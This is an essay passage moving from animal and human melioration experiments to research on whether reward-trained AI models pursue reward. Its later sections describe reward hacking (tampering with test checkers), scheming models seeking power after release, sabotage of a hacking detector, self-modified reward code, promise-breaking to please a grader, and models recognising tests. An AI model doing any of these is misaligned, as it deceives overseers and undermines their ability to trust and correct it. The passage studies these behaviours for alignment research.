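| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A always gives 2 more units of reward than B, so the learner ends up spending all its time on A and gets 2, although it could have got 4 by never choosing A. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the option with the higher reward spreads while the average reward falls, but here the learner harms itself.

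Taking A away would double this learner's income. A perfect maximiser can never gain from losing an option, since it could have left the option alone. Herrnstein thinks addicts are in this learner's position. Heavy use of a drug reduces the pleasure of both the drug and everything else, yet the drug still seems the better choice each time. Giving it up completely may then be better than the level of use the addict settles at, even if occasional use would be better still.

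People find the mistake hard to see even when they are given the numbers. Herrnstein asked people to imagine a tennis player choosing between lobs and passing shots. A lob wins the point 90% of the time when it is a surprise and 10% when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% of the time as a surprise and 30% when expected. Almost everyone proposed using whichever shot was currently working better. A player who does this ends up hitting lobs two thirds of the time, and both shots then win about 37% of points. With only 39% lobs, the player would win 44% of points overall. But lobs would then win far more often than passing shots, which would tempt the player to hit more of them.

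### Pigeons that learned to earn less

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested whether pigeons would favour the key with the higher local rate of food even when this gave them less food overall. How a bird divided its time between two keys in one period determined how much food each key gave in the next. At first, melioration and maximisation both predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the food rates so that melioration predicted they would spend between 75% and 87.5% of their time there. All three pigeons shifted to that range, and their overall rate of food dropped substantially.

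The experiment used only three birds, but Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated it and found that most of their pigeons also followed the local rates. The rule the birds use is less certain. Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular maximizing characterizes choice on Vaughan's (1981) procedure*, modified the procedure and concluded that pigeons choose whichever key is more likely to deliver food on the next peck, without averaging over any longer period. Defenders of melioration replied that this theory was too ambiguous for others to test. This dispute matters little to the question of whether pigeons maximise their total food, because both rules ignore how current choices affect later rewards.

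Melioration has a similar ambiguity. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that the theory doesn't specify the period over which an animal calculates local rates, and so simulates it with three different periods. Melioration has also made wrong predictions. In *Choice in Transition* (1988), pigeons that had learned to prefer one key kept their preference after both keys stopped giving food, contrary to melioration's prediction.

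### People with money at stake

Herrnstein's group also gave people a task with the same structure as the worked example. In each trial, they chose one of two keys, earned two cents and then waited. The wait was two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often a person had chosen key 1 in the last ten trials. Someone who always chose key 1 waited six seconds each time, while someone who always chose key 2 waited four. Each choice of key 1 saved two seconds immediately but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, so it increased the total waiting time by two seconds.

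None of the 17 people maximised their earnings in the ten minutes they had. All but one chose key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% chose it at least nine times out of ten. Always choosing key 1 earned only 67% of the maximum.

A learner might do this because it doesn't know about the delayed loss, or because it knows but is too impatient to care. To separate these explanations, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues gave three groups of 12 people different hints about a task with the same structure (*Utility Maximization and Melioration*, 1993).

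| Hint | Choices of the quicker option in the final third | People who came close to maximising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Repeated choices may change the speed of both options | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Which option speeds both up and which slows both down | 40% | 3 of 12 |

The hints changed what people knew but not how impatient they were, so ignorance must explain much of the failure to maximise. It doesn't explain all of it, since nine people failed even when the instructions almost gave them the answer. Some of them said they hadn't believed the hint because their own experience seemed to contradict it. The group with the vaguer hint did worse with practice, choosing the quicker option 58% of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73% in the last third.

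Herrnstein and colleagues tested for impatience by making each coin that dropped cost the person money. Choosing the quicker coin slowed the coins down overall, so impatience would now help. People did slightly better, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. Making the delayed effect of each choice easier to notice helped more clearly. When the waits depended on the last three choices instead of the last ten, people chose the quicker option about 46% of the time, down from about 85%. When the coins differed in value instead of speed, and the amounts were shown on the screen, people picked the better-looking option only about 30% of the time, compared with almost 80% when the coins differed in speed.

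These people had come to earn money, so in any ordinary sense they were pursuing it. Failing to maximise a reward is therefore not evidence that a learner doesn't want it. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) go further in *Melioration as rational choice*, arguing that melioration can be reasonable for someone who must learn from limited experience how present choices affect later ones.

### Where matching is as good as maximising

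Defenders of maximisation have a better reply than impatience, which is that matching often earns an animal as much as anything could. John Staddon and Susan Motheral showed this in 1978 for the kind of procedure in which Herrnstein discovered the matching law. Suppose food becomes available on a key V minutes after the bird last collected some, on average, and the bird pecks that key n times a minute at random. It then takes another 1/n minutes to find the food, so

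food per minute = 1 / (V + 1/n) = n / (Vn + 1)

Dividing by n gives the food per peck, 1 / (Vn + 1). Differentiating gives the food gained from an extra peck per minute, 1 / (Vn + 1)². The second quantity is the square of the first, so if two keys give equal food per peck, an extra peck also adds the same amount of food on both. The bird then can't gain by moving pecks from one key to the other, so in this model matching maximises food.

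Even where matching gets birds the most food, they are more plausibly guided by local rates, meaning the food each key yields per peck, than by their total food. Suppose a bird pecks 60 times a minute at two keys, where food becomes available after 2 and 4 minutes. If it matches, it pecks the richer key 40 times a minute and the other 20 times, and gets 44.44 pieces of food an hour. If it splits its pecks evenly, it gets 44.38, which is about one piece fewer every 17 hours, a difference it could hardly detect. But with an even split, the richer key yields about twice as much food per peck, which is much easier to notice.

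The two explanations predict different behaviour if one key works like a slot machine and gives food for one peck in 100, while the other still makes food available after about 2 minutes. A matching bird has to peck the timed key 49.5 times a minute for both keys to give the same amount of food per peck, and it gets 36 pieces of food an hour. The best strategy is to peck the timed key only 4.5 times a minute, just often enough to collect the available food, and use the remaining pecks on the slot machine, which gets the bird about 60 pieces an hour in total.

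Herrnstein describes a similar experiment from 1986 in which two pigeons at first divided their time almost as well as possible. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted towards matching and lost more than a third of their food. But in *Matching and maximizing with concurrent ratio-interval schedules*, Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983) gave pigeons a choice between two slot machines, one of which also advanced the other's counter. The birds preferred the one that advanced both, as maximisation predicts. Herrnstein and colleagues reply that the preference was too weak to earn the most food, though they accept that it was stronger than melioration predicts.

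How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on how often an animal that follows local rates of reward gets less food than it could. This happens at least sometimes. Pied wagtails near Oxford feed on insects that accumulate while the bird is elsewhere, and Herrnstein reports field studies in which they spent too much time on a food source that needed only occasional visits. But many foods replenish at several places at once, as in Staddon and Motheral's model. If such conditions were common enough in the past, natural selection could have favoured a simple rule of following local rates. Like the mayfly's attraction to polarised light, the rule would work well in the conditions it evolved in and fail in others.

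### Matching without any comparison

An animal may not even need to compare local rates. In 2004 the psychologist Jack McDowell published a computer model in which an animal's behaviours evolve. The simulated animal has a population of 100 possible behaviours, each a number between 0 and 1,023, and certain ranges of numbers count as pecks at a key. At every step the animal performs one behaviour at random. If food follows, behaviours with nearby numbers are more likely to become parents of the next 100. If no food follows, all are equally likely to become parents. To produce each new behaviour, the program mixes the binary digits of two parents and occasionally flips one.

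When McDowell and his colleagues gave the model two keys with timers, it approximately matched, and it undermatched in the way that animals do, with the ratio of pecks roughly equal to the ratio of food raised to the power of 0.8. If one key gives four times as much food as the other, the model pecks it about three times as often. So matching alone doesn't show that an animal works out how much food each option gives. But McDowell chose the mutation rate and how strongly food favours similar behaviours, and the results depend on both. Nobody has found a breeding population of behaviours in a brain, so the model shows only that selection could produce matching.

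### What counts as the reward

In all these experiments the researchers counted food or money as the reward, but something else may also strengthen behaviour. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* reports that pigeons came to prefer a risky option when signals showed whether a jackpot was coming. Over the last five sessions they earned an average of 51.2 rewards, compared with 91.5 in the conditions without signals. Melioration doesn't explain this, because it predicts that a pigeon will move to the option that gives more food. The most likely explanation is that the jackpot signal itself acts as a reward.

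One could then say that the pigeons were maximising reward after all, if the signals count as rewards. Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, thinks the real problem with theories of rational choice is that they can fit almost any behaviour by assuming suitable preferences. Herrnstein makes the same complaint and admits that it applies equally to theories of reinforcement. To test whether an animal maximises its reward, researchers therefore need one experiment to measure what the animal finds rewarding and another to test whether that measure, unchanged, predicts its choices.

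## Do AI systems trained by reward pursue it?

Researchers have to work out what a pigeon finds rewarding, but the developers of an AI system write its reward themselves. The reward is a number that a program calculates, such as 1 if the system's code passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so developers can see directly whether training raises it. It is much harder to tell whether the trained system wants reward. A system that writes passing code might be seeking reward, trying to write working code, or acting out of habit.

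### How reward changes a network

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a program rewards its attempts. The model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

This differs from natural selection in two ways. The objective exists before training starts, as it did for AlphaEvolve, and developers can calculate which changes will help instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance. They do this by computing the gradient, which lists how fast the objective would rise or fall with each parameter. In a network with a trillion parameters, a small random step typically changes the objective by about a millionth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half of all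 random steps change it in the wrong direction.

A model's policy is the set of probabilities π(a) with which it makes each possible attempt a. If r(a) is the reward for an attempt, the average reward is Σ π(a) r(a). Its gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a), where ∇ means "the gradient of". Because ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), this is the same as

Σ π(a) × r(a) ∇log π(a)

which is an average over the attempts the model actually makes. The training program can therefore let the model try a task and then change its parameters θ by

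Δθ = η × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

where η is a small number that sets the step size. This is the policy-gradient update. The term ∇log π(a) points in the direction that makes the same attempt more likely, and the reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction.

Suppose a model either solves a coding problem properly or cheats on the tests, and a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of cheating, determines how often it does each. It starts at 50%, and η is 0.4. If it cheats and gets a reward of 1, its probability of cheating rises to 55%. A reward of 0.5 would raise it to 52.5%, and a reward of zero would leave it unchanged. (In practice developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that below-average attempts become less likely.)

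If p is the probability of cheating, its expected change is about

η × p²(1 − p)² × (reward for cheating − reward for solving)

Cross's rule for learning by reward has p(1 − p) where this update has p²(1 − p)². Both push behaviour in the same direction, but this update strengthens rare behaviour more slowly. Under this update, cheating spreads about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%, compared with 25 times under Cross's rule.

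Like Cross's rule, this update can't strengthen a behaviour the model never tries, so its effect depends heavily on what the model already does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) treats the probability of a behaviour before reinforcement learning as one of the main influences on whether the training succeeds, and varies it by first training models to produce a chosen sentence more or less often. *Countdown-Code*, which lets models either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer, reports that cheating in as little as 1% of the earlier training examples can be enough for models to learn to cheat.

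### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent isn't selection in the usual sense, because there is only one network and it leaves no copies. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a broader definition that requires neither a population nor reproduction. Under this definition, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

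Arthur thinks the usual way of training networks meets all three conditions. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, so the parameters vary randomly. Steps are larger when the network performs badly than when it performs well, so good states last longer. Even the larger steps are small enough that each state resembles the last. He accepts that the gradient biases the variation, but sees little harm in counting it anyway, and compares it to selective breeding.

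The comparison with breeding seems weak, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but doesn't decide which mutations they have. If developers calculated the gradient from all the training data at once, they would remove the random variation and the network would usually still improve, whereas a population without variation would stop evolving. Arthur's definition may be useful for other purposes, but it groups together processes that depend on chance in quite different ways.

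The comparison with natural selection works better for reinforcement learning. A model's attempts at a task vary at random, and reward makes the successful kinds more common, much as Skinner described for rats. But the things that vary and spread are ways of behaving, not networks.

### Raising reward and wanting it

When the tasks and the reward stay fixed, training usually raises average reward until it levels off. So this kind of training has an objective, which natural selection often lacks. Self-play, in which systems learn by competing with each other, is an exception. Two systems that learn rock, paper, scissors this way can keep cycling through the same strategies, as each improves against the other's current strategy.

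Rising reward may even be a bad sign, because a model can exploit loopholes in its tests, as AlphaEvolve did. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers.

None of this settles whether the model pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) suggests a test in which the model can either get reward without finishing the task or finish the task without reward. A "reward optimizer" would reliably choose the reward. He doesn't expect policy gradients to produce systems whose main aim is reward, because reward only strengthens whatever led to it.

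Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to act on that information. The robot may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but no reward has ever strengthened a tendency to act on this fact. If it now cares about tidying up, it has a reason not to press the button itself, since the reward could train it to press the button and stop tidying.

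Training favours whichever systems get the most reward, but Turner argues that it doesn't favour seeking reward over any other trait that goes along with getting it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training can't distinguish seeking reward from seeking the goal or seeking red things. The same problem arose in applying the Price equation to white, thick-furred hares, and again an experiment can separate the traits. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

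Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for robots. A language model is trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so its outputs may already take into account what will score well, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed how pretraining would affect his argument. A second problem, raised in a reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that training can produce a system that itself learns. After practising thousands of tasks, such a system might acquire the general skill of finding out what earns reward and doing it.

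People are also an awkward case for Turner, because he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about natural agents. Reward has to be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, but it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve, and it isn't obvious that one thing can be both.

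### The evolution analogy

Turner also points out that evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the same fact to warn that developers who train a system very hard to do one thing shouldn't expect it to want that thing. Selection shaped our ancestors for millions of years, and we still invented contraception. Soares asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that worked out more accurately where to live to have more descendants. Few people would agree, and their reason for refusing would have nothing to do with how many descendants they would have.

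Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, replies that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never selection's target. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the pale ones breed but only some of the darker ones. Each copy of the pale version of a gene then leaves 45 copies, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. These figures measure how much the breeder favours paleness, but it would be strange to say that he is breeding for fitness. Sotala adds that people still want many of the things selection favoured, including children. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

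Sotala seems right that in biology there may be no single quantity that selection keeps raising. But reward differs from fitness because developers write it down and can hold it fixed. People's continued love of children is also less reassuring than he suggests, because a model could keep a tendency that earned reward in training and apply it where it does harm, like the mayflies that lay their eggs on roads.

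Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training are too different for us to learn about one from the other. He mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did, but he thinks the analogy fails for goals too. Evolution changes genes once a generation. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years between generations, and almost all of what it learned is lost at death. If culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of that learning, it moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network itself at every step.

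Pope thinks that what one person learns in a lifetime is a better comparison. Evidence from addicts and pigeons would then be more relevant than evidence from contraception, but it doesn't give a simple answer either.

If selection for fitness produced people who don't seek fitness, that one counterexample is enough to show that training a system for X doesn't by itself imply that it wants X. But evolution is a single case with a different mechanism, so we can't infer from it how often neural networks will fail to want what they were trained for, or what they will want when that happens.

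### Several motives, one behaviour

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed treating training as selection among patterns of thought. A pattern spreads if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. They drew this as a causal graph, which in simplified form is a chain:

pattern of thought → action → tests passed → reward → reinforcement → influence on the released model → power after release

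A pattern can be directed at any step that leads to reward and still produce almost the same behaviour during training. One of the tests for a coding task may be wrong, so that only code with a special exception for that test gets full reward.

| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Why it adds the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of narrow drives (a "kludge") | Things that usually lead to reward, such as passing tests | The test would fail otherwise |
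| Reward-seeker | Reward | Passing the test brings reward |
| Schemer | Something it can get only after release, such as power | High reward makes it more likely to be released unchanged |

All three could earn the maximum reward, so reward alone can't determine which one develops. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests other influences. Reward-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies to every task, so training may repeatedly strengthen the same pattern. But a schemer also needs to reason that reward is useful for its real goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference during training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

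"Seeking reward" also has more than one meaning. Basic policy-gradient methods strengthen an action at time t in proportion to its return, which counts only present and future rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. One system might pursue all the reward in an episode, while another pursues only the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, the two behave identically. But if a late action could secretly increase an earlier reward, only the first system would have a reason to take it.

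A toy calculation shows how the variety of training tasks might favour reward-seekers. Suppose a model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the rest 50%, but this gap of 0.3 halves every ten rounds as the model gets better at the task itself. Under the replicator equation, the log odds of reasoning about reward rise each round by the size of the gap. The total rise is 0.3 × 10 / ln 2, or 4.33, which multiplies the odds by about 76 and brings such reasoning to 7% of attempts.

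Suppose the model trains on two kinds of task. Skill at one doesn't help with the other, but the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely. The odds of an attempt showing the habit then increase 76-fold twice, and the habit reaches 85% of attempts. With three kinds of task it exceeds 99%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, since general coding skill probably carries over too, and thinking about reward may give no advantage. Researchers would have to measure both the carryover and the advantage in real training runs.

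Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to detect reward-seekers. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed-off environment. In theory a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if this stopped the developers from releasing it, while a schemer would behave well. But the model might not believe the offer, and training against models that fail the test could favour those that distrust it. Farmers in Asia had a similar problem with barnyard grass. They kept pulling up the plants that didn't look like rice, so the grass came to resemble it.

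### Characters learned from text

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) starts instead from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. To do this well, the model must learn to imitate the people and fictional characters who appear in the text. When someone uses it as an assistant, it produces what a character called the Assistant would write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks later training mostly refines this character without changing its basic nature.

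On this view, a reward changes more than the behaviour that earned it, because the behaviour is also evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule and invented figures. Suppose the Assistant might be an honest programmer, who cheats 1% of the time when the instructions don't ask for it, a corner-cutter, who does so 50% of the time, or a saboteur, who does so 80% of the time. If the instructions do ask for cheating, the rates rise to 90%, 95% and 95%.

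| Character | Before training | After rewarded cheating that nobody asked for | After rewarded cheating on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest programmer | 90% | 15% | 90% |
| Corner-cutter | 9% | 73% | 9% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 13% | 1% |

Cheating without being asked to makes the saboteur 13 times more likely, even though the training involved no sabotage. If the instructions ask for cheating, the saboteur's probability barely changes, because an honest programmer would have done the same. The model therefore predicts that the same rewards will have different effects under different instructions.

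The effect may also improve behaviour. OpenAI added a small share of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary mix of reinforcement-learning tasks, and reports that behaviour improved well beyond the situations in that data.

Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model is an important part of the explanation, but not that it is complete. Later training might also give an AI system goals that don't belong to any character. Developers did much more of this training during 2025, so the persona selection model may fit future systems less well.

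### The same rewards under different instructions

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what models learn when they earn reward by cheating. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it had to act on its own.

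The researchers then told the model, in a line added to the training instructions, that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards were the same and the cheating was at least as common, so reward alone can't explain the fall in other misbehaviour.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which the training examples were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later wrote in English, but still in capitals, when the instruction was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned only the capitals as a habit.

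Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. Suppose training rewards flattery at level 8 on a ten-point scale, and the model starts at level 2. Training must then add 6 points. If an instruction to flatter has already raised the model to level 7, training only has to add 1, and the model ends up near 3 instead of 8 once the instruction is removed. Instructions that produce more of the bad behaviour at the start should therefore prevent more of it later, and the experiments found this. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a practical limit, which is that some instructions hardly produce the bad behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

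Inoculation may hide a tendency without removing it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious and evil. The trained model behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts about writing code also brought it back to some degree, including one that told the model to write secure code.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, found that rewarding only honest work can also increase cheating. They told GPT-4o-mini to cheat on coding problems and kept only the 146 answers in which it didn't. They then trained models on these answers without the instruction to cheat. GPT-4o cheated more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model they tried cheated more than it did after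 training with the instruction left in.

Turner considers this a success for his view, because the training strengthened the thinking behind the answers as well as the answers. About half of the written reasoning in the 146 examples mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. But the other half didn't mention tests, so the effect may partly depend on subtler traces of the original instruction. Training on the answers alone would help settle this. Like Tan's models, these learned by imitating examples, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward. Azarbal and her colleagues have since tried the reverse, in which a model makes attempts under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them under instructions that tolerate it.

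All these results are evidence against the idea that a reward fixes a motive by itself. They are weaker evidence for choosing between the remaining views. Turner can say that reward strengthened instruction-following, and Anthropic can say that reward left the character intact. Redwood Research points out that inoculation lets well-behaved motives earn nearly as much reward as any others, so selection no longer works against them.

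### Following the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether training makes models follow whatever they believe earns reward. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

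The team used two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot: promises broken | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late snapshot: promises broken | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, but only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty earned reward. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other people's preferences changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

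This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can produce something like the pursuit of reward, and it counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a minor motive. It doesn't show that the models would choose reward over everything else. Obeying a grader is less extreme than seizing control of the reward, and models have rarely done the latter in experiments. In a 2024 Anthropic study, models that had practised milder kinds of cheating altered their own reward code in fewer than one in 500 trials. The o3 snapshots also weren't finished products, and the effect varied from task to task.

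The experiment also doesn't show why the models follow the grader. OpenAI counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that current models probably value approval for its own sake, but someone who worked with o3's written reasoning concludes in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that "we can't tell what it is". Under the persona selection model, another possibility is that training has turned the Assistant into a character who tries to please graders.

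### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about situations that training didn't cover.

| If the model is mainly... | Its beliefs about the grader change on an unfamiliar task | It gets control of its own reward and believes the offer | Its pretraining text contained different AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reward-seeker | It follows the new belief | It takes the reward | Little difference after long training |
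| a schemer | It follows the belief if that helps it get released | It declines | Little difference after long training |
| a mixture of narrow drives | It behaves much as before | It carries on with the task | Little difference |
| a character learned from text | It follows the belief if the character would | It does what the character would | A large difference |

Researchers could test these predictions by training copies of one small model with the same rewards. Half of the copies would be pretrained on text without stories or articles about reward-seeking AI. Within each half, some copies would train on one kind of task and others on ten or a hundred, with and without an instruction that allows cheating. Researchers could use Højmark's method to measure how closely each copy follows the grader at several points in training.

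If reward-seeking grew with the variety of tasks even in copies trained without any text about it, that would support the behavioural selection model and the toy calculation. If removing that text nearly eliminated reward-seeking, the persona selection model would be the better explanation. Turner's view predicts that reward-seeking would grow mainly in copies that already considered reward in their early attempts. Researchers could check this by deleting those attempts before training on the rest, though the deletions might miss subtler traces, as they may have with the 146 honest answers.

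The measurements need care because models can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between a user and a grader as a trap and sided with the user. This is partly why they put their claims about graders into training documents. Questioning a model may also fail to reveal its objective. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of the programs that score its answers, and attempts to expose its objective through conversation alone failed.
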